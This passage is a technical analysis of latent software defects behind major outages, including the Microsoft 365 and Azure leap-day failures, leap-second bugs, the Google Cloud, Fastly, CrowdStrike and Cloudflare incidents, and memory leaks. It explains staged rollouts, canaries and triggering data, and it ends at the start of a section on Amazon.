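The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, but not everyone lost service for that long. Redmond began to receive email again around 10:00 UTC on 13 November, after nearly 18 hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage reached 74 countries.

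Health services were among the worst affected. IBTimes Australia reports disruption at hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Some operations did not go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. In Canada, the hospital network Unity Health Toronto declared a code grey, which signals an infrastructure failure.

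The Philippine Supreme Court and Singapore's courts had problems too, and American law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces temporarily lost email and online crime reporting, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to phone instead. Three Indian airlines had difficulty answering passengers' emails. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated total losses at about $7 billion. The figure is rough because most of the cost was delayed work, much of which people could do later.

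Email tolerates an outage like this fairly well, because a mail server that cannot deliver a message keeps retrying for a set period before giving up. Microsoft extended that period from 24 to 48 hours, and it says every queued business message eventually arrived. But some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired before Microsoft could deliver them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says no email was lost, which is true only of business mail.

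### Microsoft's planned remedies

By the time of its preliminary report, Microsoft had added server capacity, improved its monitoring and introduced further safeguards against cascades, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. The final report adds longer-term work that runs into 2027. Microsoft intends to change how it distributes traffic so that one failure no longer sets off the next. It also plans to make failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. 365Fanatic notes that some steps have no date yet.

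Most of these measures would limit the damage from the next load-triggered defect without making engineers more likely to find it before it causes an outage. That priority is sensible because the spread of this outage did more harm than the original fault. Silver's memo also lists load shedding, in which a server refuses requests it has no room for and keeps serving the rest. If the example's server receives 100,000 connections a second and sheds half, the other half still get an answer. Without shedding, the queue grows until the server stops and nobody gets an answer. Finding the defect beforehand would have required different tests, most obviously a load test on the newest hardware with the traffic the gateway actually carries.

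Judging by the memos, the gateway had failed before. Silver passed on a remark by Lamanna that the component had been through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Lamanna meant the component's history, since the July defect was only months old. If each failure was small enough to accept, nobody had a pressing reason to find out how the gateway would behave in a large one.

Microsoft now wants to resolve any future incident worldwide within an hour. Jason Henderson, president of the division responsible, set a separate goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection, and admitted that the company was not yet meeting the one-hour standard. In another incident, an urgent fix had taken five or six days to reach every server. Faster deployment would shorten an outage like November's, but it leaves less time to watch each change. The July defect would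 have passed a one-hour rollout, just as it passed one of several weeks. But Azure's network-agent update took 24 to 72 hours to crash its first machines, so a one-hour rollout would have put it on every server before any of them crashed.

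## Leap days and leap seconds: defects that wait for a date

The date of the next leap day is known in advance, unlike the hour at which the load on the Microsoft 365 gateway would cross its threshold. Date defects have still brought down large services, because programmers normally write, test and release the code on ordinary days, when it works.

The best documented cases involve one leap day and two leap seconds. A leap second is an extra second that timekeepers add to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries. It keeps UTC, which runs on atomic clocks, in step with the Earth's slightly irregular rotation.

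### Azure, 29 February 2012

Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, opened to paying customers in 2010, so 29 February 2012 was its first leap day. According to Microsoft's later account of what went wrong that day, the fault was in the guest agent, a small program inside each customer's virtual machine. When a new virtual machine started, its guest agent created a "transfer certificate" containing an encryption key and an expiry date. The guest agent sent the key to a program on the physical server, the host agent, which used it to encrypt secrets meant for that virtual machine.

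The certificate was supposed to last one year. To find the expiry date, the guest agent added one to the year and left the day and month alone. In Python, the same mistake and a correction look like this:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

start = date(2012, 2, 29)

expiry = start.replace(year=start.year + 1)   # fails: 29 February 2013 does not exist
expiry = start + timedelta(days=365)          # works: 28 February 2013
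```

A reviewer could easily approve the faulty line, and a unit test that used the current date would pass on every day except a leap day. The corrected line counts days, so it can't produce a date that doesn't exist. It would be a poor correction for an annual contract, where someone has to decide whether the anniversary falls on 28 February or 1 March. In JavaScript, the equivalent of the faulty line silently gives 1 March instead of crashing.

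At midnight UTC, the guest agents in new virtual machines began to fail. Each one tried to create a certificate that expired on 29 February 2013, failed, and exited without reporting an error. The host agent waited 25 minutes for a message, then reset the virtual machine's operating system and restarted it. After three consecutive timeouts, the host agent reported the server's hardware as faulty. Its designers had assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would report an error, and that a new virtual machine had not yet run any customer code that could have caused the failure.

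Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, and software called the Fabric Controller managed each cluster. When the Fabric Controller received the report, it took the server out of service for a person to inspect and recreated its virtual machines on other servers. This "service healing" is the right response to broken hardware, but on 29 February it spread the fault, because every recreated virtual machine needed a new certificate. After three more timeouts, the Fabric Controller took the next server out of service too.

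Virtual machines that were already running had valid certificates, so the bug did not affect them directly. But if one shared a server with a new virtual machine that kept failing, the Fabric Controller moved it too, and it then needed a new certificate. A safety limit kept whole clusters from collapsing this way. Once enough servers in a cluster were out of service, the Fabric Controller stopped both healing and software updates there.

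Many clusters were in the middle of receiving a new version of the Fabric Controller and both agents. The update kept starting new guest agents, so those clusters hit the bug immediately and reached the safety limit after exactly 75 minutes. The fault spread more slowly in other clusters. Alarms from the updating clusters stopped the rollout and alerted staff, who discovered the problem sooner because of the update.

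The clusters receiving the new version were failing fastest, so an engineer comparing clusters would have had good reason to blame that version. But the old version contained the same bug, so a rollback would not have helped. Gandalf, the monitoring system described earlier, gives most weight to recent installations and would probably have flagged the update as the cause too. Microsoft's developers nevertheless found the real cause 83 minutes after the safety limit took effect.

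They then disabled service management in every cluster worldwide, which Microsoft had never done before. Customers could no longer create, update, stop or expand their applications, which prevented them from triggering the bug by starting new virtual machines. Most applications that used several virtual machines stayed available with reduced capacity.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 February, 00:00 | Guest agents in new virtual machines begin to fail |
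| 29 February, 01:15 | Clusters receiving the update reach the safety limit |
| 29 February, 02:38 | Developers identify the bug |
| 29 February, 02:55 | Microsoft disables service management worldwide |
| 29 February, 10:11 | The corrected agent works in one production cluster, and Microsoft sends it to the others |
| 29 February, 10:47 | A faulty repair disconnects seven clusters |
| 29 February, 13:23 | Microsoft announces that service management works again in most clusters |
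| 29 February, 16:00 | The seven clusters are largely working again |
| 1 March, 10:15 | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

### A hurried repair

Microsoft successfully released the corrected guest agent in stages. Engineers tried it in a test cluster, on some of Microsoft's own applications and in one production cluster before sending it everywhere. They finished these trials seven and a half hours after discovering the bug.

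Seven clusters needed a different repair because they had only just begun the update, and most of their servers still ran the old version. The engineers decided to put all of these servers back on the old host agent, with a corrected guest agent. An update normally takes many hours per cluster because Azure limits how many of a customer's virtual machines it interrupts at once. The engineers instead chose a "blast" update, Microsoft's term for updating every server simultaneously.

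The engineers first tested the repair on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but they did not check whether the machines could reach the network. The repair package combined the old host agent with a networking component written for the new one, and the two were incompatible. When the engineers installed it, every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that the leap-day bug had not affected. Azure's access-control and messaging services ran in these clusters, so applications elsewhere that depended on them also failed.

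A canary could easily have exposed the networking fault, which disconnected every virtual machine at once. A few minutes on one server would have been enough if the check had included the network. The engineers skipped the stages because they were hurrying to fix the leap-day bug, which staging could not have found.

Microsoft quickly produced a corrected package, and this time tested network connections before installing it on all the servers at once. The repeated changes had corrupted some servers, which staff spent the rest of the day restoring by hand. Full recovery took more than 34 hours. Microsoft gave every customer of the affected services a 33% credit for the month, whether or not the outage had affected them.

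Microsoft promised better tests for time-related bugs and said it had already reviewed its code for them. It also planned to detect a guest agent's failure to start immediately instead of after 75 minutes. This would shorten the response to any fault that causes such a failure, including faults that nobody has thought to test for.

### The leap second of 30 June 2012

Four months later, a leap second exposed a defect in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. A leap second makes a day 86,401 seconds long instead of 86,400, and an official clock shows 23:59:60 before midnight. Linux counts time in seconds since the start of 1970 and allows exactly 86,400 for every day, so it has no number for the extra second. Instead, the kernel, the core of the operating system, sets its clock back by a second and counts the same second twice.

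The kernel also has timers, which wake a sleeping program at a time it requested. They calculated the time of day by adding a stored offset to a separate clock that never goes backwards. When the kernel set the time of day back by one second, it should have reduced this offset by the same amount. The code that inserted the leap second didn't do this, so the timers ended up one second ahead of the clock that programs read.

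Suppose the clock reads 00:00:10.0 and a program requests a sleep until 00:00:10.1. The timers are a second ahead, at 00:00:11.0, so they wake the program immediately. The program checks the clock, finds it is still too early, and repeats the request. It loops this way as fast as the processor can manage, when the processor should have been idle for a tenth of a second. Any such wait shorter than a second had the same effect, while longer ones ended a second early.

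Servers running databases and Java programs, which make many short waits, suddenly became very busy while doing almost no useful work, and this continued long after the leap second had passed. An operator could end it by restarting the machine or by setting the clock, even to the time it already showed, because setting the clock made the kernel correct the offset. The length of an outage therefore depended largely on how soon the operator discovered one of these remedies.

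Setnam Shemar of Britain's National Physical Laboratory said in UA.News' *Versailles backs replacing leap seconds with a leap hour* that some operating systems could not handle a 61-second minute and that servers froze. Reddit and LinkedIn were disrupted, and Qantas flights were delayed. Shemar's summary doesn't separate the timer fault from other leap-second problems, so it doesn't show how much of the disruption the timers caused.

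The previous leap second was on 31 December 2008, so any code that programmers added or changed in the next three and a half years did not run during a real one until June 2012. Thousands of organizations with little else in common ran the same kernel, so their machines reached the faulty code at the same instant.

### Cloudflare, 1 January 2017

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, and provides DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. Graham-Cumming describes in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* how the company's own DNS software, RRDNS, failed at the leap second that ended 2016.

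Some Cloudflare customers use one name as an alias for another, and RRDNS then has to ask a second server, called a resolver, for the address. RRDNS measures how long each resolver takes to answer and sends more questions to the faster ones. This line, in the programming language Go, calculated the time taken:

```go
rtt := time.Now().Sub(start)
```

RRDNS timed each lookup by subtracting the time it sent the question from the time the answer arrived. If the clock went back by a second during a 5-millisecond lookup, the result was 5 − 1,000, or −995 milliseconds. RRDNS smoothed its measurements over many lookups, so one such result did no harm, but a few of them made the smoothed value negative. RRDNS used this value to choose a resolver at random, with a standard Go function that stops with an error (a "panic") if its argument is negative. Other code caught the panic and kept the program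 running, but some DNS lookups failed.

The leap second reached all 102 of Cloudflare's data centres at once, but the defect affected only a small number of machines. A measured lookup time could be negative only if the lookup was in progress when the clock changed, and most lookups took a few milliseconds. At its peak, the defect affected about 0.2% of DNS queries and less than 1% of web requests.

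Programmers can avoid this defect by measuring durations with a monotonic clock, which never goes backwards. Go did not offer one in January 2017, but version 1.9, released later that year, added a monotonic reading to `time.Now()`, so the same line of code now gives the correct result.

Cloudflare's engineers confirmed the problem after 34 minutes. They installed a fix on one canary machine at 00:55 UTC and had confirmed it in a canary data centre by 01:03. They began rolling it out everywhere at 01:48, and it reached most of the affected data centres by 02:50. The last effects ended at 06:45.

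Staging the fix took the engineers less than an hour and gave them strong evidence that it worked. Unrepaired machines kept failing because the negative values were still in their memory, so the engineers could immediately compare a repaired machine with the failing ones.

### Leap smearing

Large technology companies had been looking for ways to keep leap seconds away from their software. The best known is leap smearing, in which a company's time servers run slightly slow for several hours to spread out the extra second, so no clock has to go back. International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* describes companies spreading it over a day, which makes each second longer by 1/86,400, or about 12 parts in a million.

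With smearing, the 5-millisecond lookup in the Cloudflare example would be wrong by about 58 billionths of a second and could not be negative. The Linux kernel would never insert a leap second, so the timers would keep the right offset. The faulty code stays in place in both cases, and smearing removes the trigger only as long as every machine gets its time from a server that smears.

A smeared clock is also wrong by design. If a company spreads the second from noon to noon, its clocks are half a second behind UTC just before the leap second and half a second ahead just after it. If another company chooses different hours, the two companies' clocks disagree. *Projets de résolution*, a set of draft resolutions from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which produces UTC, cites this inconsistency as a reason to end leap seconds.

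Without smearing, a machine normally receives notice of a leap second from a time server. Strowes measured a large public pool of such servers around the end of 2016 and found that some never announced the leap second. Immediately after the leap second, about 2% of the servers wrongly announced another one for the end of January. A machine that relied on one of these servers could have set its clock back on a day with no leap second.

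### The decision to end leap seconds

On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the BIPM's governing body, voted at Versailles to stop adding leap seconds to UTC. According to Infobae's *El Tiempo Universal Coordinado (UTC) continuo, sin 'segundos intercalares', entrará en vigor* (2026), the change takes effect on 20 May 2027. The maximum allowed difference between UTC and time based on the Earth's rotation will then rise from 0.9 seconds to one hour. The leap second of 31 December 2016, the 27th since 1972, will probably remain the last.

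The conference had already agreed in 2022 to raise the limit, but BIPM's *Resolution 4* allowed until 2035. It moved the date forward because the Earth has recently been rotating faster, which could have forced timekeepers to remove a second for the first time. Experts at a workshop in March 2025 estimated a 30% chance of such a negative leap second by 2035. The BIPM draft warns that critical infrastructure is largely unprepared for one and estimates that preparing would cost industry about as much as the millennium bug did.

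Reports differ on who opposed the resolution. Infobae's *Quiénes son los miembros de la Conferencia General de Pesas y Medidas* (2026) says that only Russia voted against it. *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that Britain and Russia opposed the proposal, and that Russia was worried about its Glonass navigation satellites. Both reports could be true if Britain objected in the debate but did not vote against the resolution.

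The decision removes one trigger but may create another. Some programs and radio time signals were designed for a gap of less than a second between UTC and the Earth's rotation. Any such program that can't handle a larger gap now contains a latent defect, which will cause a failure when the gap exceeds the program's limit. Nobody can calculate that date exactly because the Earth's rotation is irregular. An international radio conference has allowed a transition period until 2035, or 2040 at the latest for equipment that owners can't replace sooner.

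### Why spare machines do not help

Large services stay available because their machines usually fail at different times. Suppose each of 10,000 machines fails once a year at a random moment and takes an hour to repair. On average, only about one machine is out of service at any time, and the others can take over its work. If a leap-day defect instead makes all 10,000 fail at midnight on 29 February, no working machine is left to take over. Moving the work to another region doesn't help if the machines there run the same code and use the same clock.

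Careful staging doesn't spread these failures out, although some may appear later than others. Azure's bug affected a virtual machine only when the machine needed a new certificate, and Cloudflare's caused failures only when a lookup was in progress. But each bug became active everywhere at the same moment, so engineers had no unaffected region in which to study it first.

Programs that use local time are a partial exception. In February, Auckland is 13 hours ahead of UTC and 18 hours ahead of New York, so a company with customers in New Zealand could see a leap-day failure there 18 hours before it reached New York. Azure's certificates used UTC, so Microsoft had no such warning. However, leap day began in UTC at four in the afternoon at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, when developers were more likely to be at work than at midnight.

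The main advantage of calendar dates is that engineers know when the trigger will come. They can have staff ready, postpone other releases, or set a test machine's clock to the date in advance. Leap seconds gave them less time. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* notes that timekeepers announced each one only about six months ahead.

### The next known dates

The next leap day is Tuesday, 29 February 2028. Code written since 1 March 2024 will reach its first real leap day then. That includes most of the code that AI has written at Google, where AI's share of new code has risen steeply since 2024. Mistakes about leap years can also cause failures on other dates. For example, 31 December 2028 will be day 366 of the year, and a program that reserves space for only 365 days may fail then.

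The other widely known date is 19 January 2038. Many older programs store the time as a signed 32-bit integer that counts seconds since the start of 1970. One bit holds the sign, which leaves 31 for the number, so the count reaches its largest possible value, 2³¹ − 1 or 2,147,483,647, on that date.

| Stored number | Date and time (UTC) |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000,000,000 | 18 May 2033, 03:33:20 |
| 2,147,483,647 | 19 January 2038, 03:14:07 |
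| −2,147,483,648 | 13 December 1901, 20:45:52 |

One second after a 32-bit clock reaches its largest value, the sign bit typically changes and the number becomes −2,147,483,648, which the program reads as a date in 1901. A machine with that date would reject every security certificate as not yet valid. Azure's certificate bug would have stopped affecting new virtual machines at the end of the leap day, but a 32-bit clock stays wrong until someone repairs or replaces it.

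Storing the time in 64 bits postpones the limit by about 292 billion years, and most current operating systems already do so. The remaining risk is mainly in old file formats, database columns and small devices that their owners rarely update. Some programs will reach the limit early because they calculate future dates. A program that issues ten-year certificates and stores their expiry dates in 32 bits will start to fail in January 2028, a few weeks before that year's leap day.

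## Google Cloud 2025 and Fastly 2021: code that no input had reached

Engineers can look up the next leap day years ahead, but they usually can't know when a program will first receive an input that it mishandles, because that depends on what a customer or colleague does. At Google Cloud, such an input arrived on 12 June 2025, two weeks after the defect was released. At Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies, it came after 27 days in 2021, and at the security company CrowdStrike it came after nearly five months in 2024.

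Each time, the input was new data for a program already running: a policy at Google, a customer's setting at Fastly and a file of detection patterns at CrowdStrike. Google and CrowdStrike had released their programs in stages but sent the data everywhere at once.

### Google's new quota check

Programs use a cloud service by sending requests to its API, its interface for other software. Before Google Cloud carries out a request, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Each region has its own Service Control and policy database. According to Google's full report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy change reaches all these databases almost instantly because Google manages quotas globally.

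On 29 May 2025 Google added some further quota checks to Service Control and released the new version region by region. Part of the new code needed a policy change before it would run, and no such change arrived during the rollout. Google has not published the code, but this invented Python sketch has the same kind of fault:

```python
def check_quota(request, policy):
    if policy.extra_check is None:            # true for every policy before 12 June
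        return "allow"
    limit = policy.extra_check.quota.limit    # crashes if quota is blank
    return "allow" if request.usage <= limit else "refuse"
```

In the sketch, every request before 12 June exits at the first `return`, so a canary could handle a trillion of them without running the last two lines. The formula for how long a rare trigger takes to appear gives no useful estimate here, as with a date defect.

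At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and within seconds every region had a copy. In its first report, Google (2025) blamed an automated quota update. Service Control followed a null pointer, which is a reference to data that doesn't exist, and crashed because it had no code to handle the error. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Running a separate copy of Service Control in each region gave no protection, because every copy had the same code and read the same policies.

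Google lists more than 70 affected Google Cloud products and ten from Google Workspace, its office suite, including Gmail and Google Meet. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, as most had in Azure's leap-day outage, but customers had trouble with anything that required a new request to Google's APIs. At Ventrata, some web orders and payments failed.

The outage looked less uniform from outside Google. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that identical requests to Fitbit from different parts of the world produced timeouts, errors and normal replies. Spotify consistently returned a code meaning that the sender lacked permission. ThousandEyes infers that the bad policy spread at varying speeds, and that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a refusal instead of crashing. Google mentions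 neither, and its account of a spread within seconds is more reliable because its engineers could examine the database directly. Services also differ in how often they check permissions and how they handle a missing response, which could explain much of the variation.

### Why one region took longer to recover

The new code had an emergency off-switch, which Google calls a red button. The switch let engineers disable the new checks without first writing a fix.

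| Time since the outage began | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the off-switch |
| 25 minutes | The off-switch is ready |
| 40 minutes | The off-switch has reached every region, and the smaller regions begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public report |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1 has recovered |
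| About 3 hours | The main outage ends in us-central1 |

The public report came late because the outage had also taken down the system Google uses to publish such reports. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

The last two times in the table come from Google's first report. In the full report, Google says us-central1, a large region in Iowa, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) counts 7 hours and 27 minutes until Google marked the whole incident resolved.

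Once the off-switch reached us-central1, the bad policy could no longer crash Service Control. But many copies of the program were restarting at the same time, and each had to read the same database table before it could work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 copies restart at once and the database can answer 500 requests a second. The last copy waits ten seconds. If copies time out after five seconds and retry, the database receives thousands of new requests while it is still working through the old ones, and the queue grows.

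The usual protection is randomized exponential backoff. A program that gets no answer waits one second before it tries again, then two, then four, and adds a random amount to each wait. Without the random amount, copies that failed together would retry together. If the 5,000 copies spread their requests evenly over 20 seconds, the database would receive 250 a second, half of what it can handle.

Service Control lacked this protection. Google's engineers had to spread the load by limiting how fast new copies started and sending some of the traffic to databases in other regions. The missing backoff was a second latent defect, and only a mass restart in a large region could trigger it. Lorin Hochstein (2025), who writes a blog about software outages, writes in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that a system works differently during recovery and that this state is very hard to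 test.

### Would a feature flag have caught the defect?

Google concluded that if a feature flag had protected the new code, "the issue would have been caught in staging". Google uses flags to switch a feature on gradually, by region and by project, starting with its internal projects.

Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the defect had caused no failure in two weeks of production. He wonders whether a flag would have led somebody to test the faulty path by hand, and says he doesn't know enough about Google's development process to judge. He does not claim that the staging environment also lacked the triggering policy. But a flag only switches code on, and this code also needed a policy with blank fields to fail, so whether the flag would have helped depends on which policies were present when engineers used it.

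| How engineers use the flag | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| They switch it on everywhere before 12 June, while no policy uses the new checks | The same outage |
| They try it on internal projects with a complete, correct policy | The trial succeeds, and the same outage follows later |
| They try it on internal projects with a policy that has the same blank fields | Service Control crashes in the trial |
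| It is still off in most regions when the bad policy arrives | An outage only where the flag is on |

Google's claim holds in the third case. An engineer writing a test policy by hand probably wouldn't leave fields blank by accident, so the trial would probably have needed either deliberately bad data or a policy from the automated system that made the mistake. Google may have such a procedure, but it doesn't describe one.

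The fourth case depends on timing. If Google had switched the flag on region by region at a steady rate over four weeks from 29 May, about half the regions would have had it on by 12 June. A one-week schedule would have ended on 5 June and prevented nothing. Switching the flag on project by project might protect customers less than it seems to, because a null pointer stops the whole program. If one copy of Service Control handles requests from many projects, a crash caused by an internal project would also interrupt customers in that region.

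So the claim is too confident, although a flag could have made the outage much smaller. Google has promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also plans to let Service Control "fail open", so requests go through when a check breaks. This protects against a much wider range of bad inputs, because nobody has to predict the input. It suits quota checks, since little harm follows if some customers exceed their limits for an hour. It is riskier for permission checks, because it could expose customers' data to strangers. Service Control checks both quotas and permissions, which may be one reason Google also intends to separate its functions.

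Hochstein objects more broadly to explanations of the form "if we had done this, the outage would not have happened", because they make the engineers seem careless without explaining why their choices made sense at the time. Google's engineers had thought enough about the risk to build an off-switch, but they did not use a feature flag, and Google does not explain why.

### One customer's setting at Fastly

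Fastly runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world so that visitors can load them from nearby. Nick Rockwell, then a Fastly executive, writes in *Summary of June 8 outage* that the company began deploying a new version of its software on 12 May 2021. The new version contained a bug that could be triggered only by a particular customer configuration in particular circumstances.

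Early on 8 June a customer made a change that met those conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network began to return errors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution lists the New York Times, the Guardian, Twitch, Reddit and the British government's homepage among the sites that visitors could not reach.

Fastly's monitoring detected the problem at 09:48 UTC, one minute after it began, and engineers found the configuration responsible at 10:27. Customers of such networks change their settings routinely, as ThousandEyes (2021) points out, so the change would not have stood out. The engineers disabled the configuration, and Rockwell writes that 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes of the start, or by 10:36. In his timeline, however, affected services only began to recover at 10:36, and most had recovered by 11:00. Both can be true if Fastly's servers were ready before its customers'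 sites were working again. Some customers avoided the worst of the outage by switching to another provider.

Disabling the configuration removed the trigger but did not fix the bug. Fastly began installing a permanent fix at 17:25, nearly seven hours after services had started to recover. Until the fix was installed, another customer with the same combination of settings could have triggered the bug again, unless Fastly was blocking that combination.

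Google's policy contained a mistake, so a check that rejected blank fields could have stopped it. The Fastly customer's setting was valid, and any input check should have accepted it. To find the bug in advance, Fastly would have had to test its software with that combination of settings, and there may be far too many combinations to test them all. Twenty on/off options can be combined in about a million ways (2²⁰), and thirty in about a billion.

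Rockwell does not say whether the May deployment went out in stages, although his remark that Fastly "began" it on 12 May would fit a gradual rollout. Stages would have made little difference if no customer had yet used the harmful configuration. He also does not explain how one customer's setting could affect others. This probably happened because customers share servers, so a fault that one customer triggers can stop a server from answering requests for everyone else's pages.

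### CrowdStrike's detection file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new sensor version goes first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Version 7.11 became generally available on 28 February 2024.

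The sensor also reads files of detection patterns, which describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sends these files out separately so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack. In 2024 it did not stage their rollout, and a customer who stayed a version behind on the sensor still received new patterns.

Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which programs on one machine exchange messages. Each pattern for detecting these attacks had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch was harmless while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not look up a value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The first four patterns sent to customers, in March and April,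 also had one there.

CrowdStrike also ran a stress test in March with a pattern that matched every possible value. Such a test is good for checking whether frequent matches slow a machine down, but it could not reveal this fault because the sensor never has to read the missing value when any value would match.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which checked the 21st field for a specific value. A validation program had approved it because the program was built on the same mistaken assumption that the sensor supplied 21 values. When Windows next reported a message between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which made it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's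 *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike cites the success of the earlier patterns as one reason for releasing the July ones. After four sound patterns, and with no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that the next is sound. That is low for a file going to millions of machines, and even 83% was too high an estimate because the new pattern was the first to use the 21st field.

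Microsoft's certification tests for the sensor had a similar gap. They ran each version with the detection files current at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

### Staging code and staging data

| | Google Cloud | Fastly | CrowdStrike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the code | 29 May 2025 | From 12 May 2021 | 28 February 2024 |
| Triggering data | Policy with blank fields | Valid customer setting | Pattern that used the 21st field |
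| Arrival of the data | 12 June 2025 | 8 June 2021 | 19 July 2024 |
| Days between | 14 | 27 | 142 |
| Stages for the code | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Stages for the data | No | Apparently not | No |
| Extent of the failure | Every region | 85% of the network | 8.5 million devices |

CrowdStrike correctly stresses that its file was configuration data and not code, but data helps determine which parts of a program run. When Google's policy arrived, every region at once began running Service Control code that had never run in production. The effect was much the same as if Google had installed new code everywhere without a canary.

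Sending the data to a canary first would probably have caught all three defects within minutes. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, Fastly's monitoring detected the problem within one, and a single CrowdStrike test machine would have crashed the next time one program sent a message to another. If Google had sent the policy to one of its forty regions and waited ten minutes, only that region would have failed, and engineers could have withdrawn the policy before the other 39 received it. This method would not work for defects triggered by a date.

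Google now plans to send out globally shared data gradually, with time between steps to detect problems. CrowdStrike has added canaries and waiting periods for its detection files and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

Both companies give up some of the speed that was the reason for sending the data everywhere at once. A detection file may protect customers against an attack that is already under way. A policy that removes a dismissed employee's access should not take 12 hours to reach the last region. Hochstein also asks what new problems staging might create, since regions will hold different versions of the same data while a change spreads. If Google lowers a customer's quota, for example, one region may refuse requests that another still accepts. He wonders whether that kind of inconsistency will cause an outage in a few years.

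Data released in stages also needs enough bake time, the wait between stages, for monitoring to detect failures. Google Cloud reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter for its Gemini AI models opened a code path that failed only for certain requests. Customers began seeing errors at 04:37 Pacific time, and automated monitoring alerted engineers 17 minutes later, so a ten-minute wait would probably have ended before the alert.

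Off-switches are especially hard to release in stages because engineers want them to work everywhere immediately. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare, the network company whose DNS software failed at the 2017 leap second, released its software in stages but sent configuration worldwide within seconds. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were rolling out protection against a security flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. The change caused an error in an internal testing tool, so they turned the tool off with a global switch, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

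The switch made Cloudflare's servers skip a rule. Engineers had used it before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute". Later code assumed that every such rule had produced a result, and failed when it tried to look up a result that did not exist. Cloudflare says this error had gone undetected for many years. Converge Digest reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

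Cloudflare had another global outage less than three weeks earlier, after a change to database permissions. It then began a programme to release configuration in stages with automatic rollback, and has since reported finishing the work needed to prevent both outages. An emergency switch still has to act fast, but engineers can try it beforehand on a test machine with every type of rule they might need to turn off.

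## Memory leaks and counter overflows: failures that depend on running time

The programs at Google, Fastly and CrowdStrike failed when they received data unlike any they had handled before. A program can also fail on ordinary data if it runs long enough. It may have a memory leak, which gradually uses up the machine's memory, or a counter that reaches the largest number it can hold. Installing a new version restarts the program, which frees the memory and usually resets the counter to zero, so a canary starts as far from the failure as possible.

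### How long a leak takes to cause a failure

A leaking program fails when the machine has no memory left to spare:

time to failure = spare memory / memory lost per second

Suppose a machine has 4 GB of spare memory and a new software version leaks 200 bytes on every request. At 100 requests a second, it leaks 20,000 bytes a second and uses up the spare memory in 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

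| Time since restart | Memory lost | Share of the spare memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 72 MB | 1.8% |
| 12 hours | 864 MB | 22% |
| 24 hours | 1.7 GB | 43% |
| 56 hours | 4 GB | 100% |

A program that normally uses 12 GB of a machine's 16 GB of memory might leak so slowly that an alarm set at 90% memory use goes off only after about 33 hours. That leak would pass a one-hour canary. It would also pass the 12 hours for which AWS watches its first region, if the alarm were the only check.

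A check on the rate of growth would do much better, and a larger canary does help here. Suppose ordinary differences between machines give memory use a standard deviation of about 200 MB. Nobody would notice an extra 72 MB on a single machine. But if engineers compare the average of 100 canary machines with the average of 100 control machines, the typical difference due to chance is only about 28 MB. After two hours the leak has added 144 MB, five times as much.

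Comparing a canary's memory use with that of control machines works only if engineers restart the control machines too. A program that has run for days has usually filled its caches, which are copies of data it keeps in memory for speed. A freshly restarted canary will therefore often use less memory than a control machine that has not been restarted, even if the canary has a leak. Comparing the same machine before and after the installation has the same weakness.

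### Amazon, 22 October 2012

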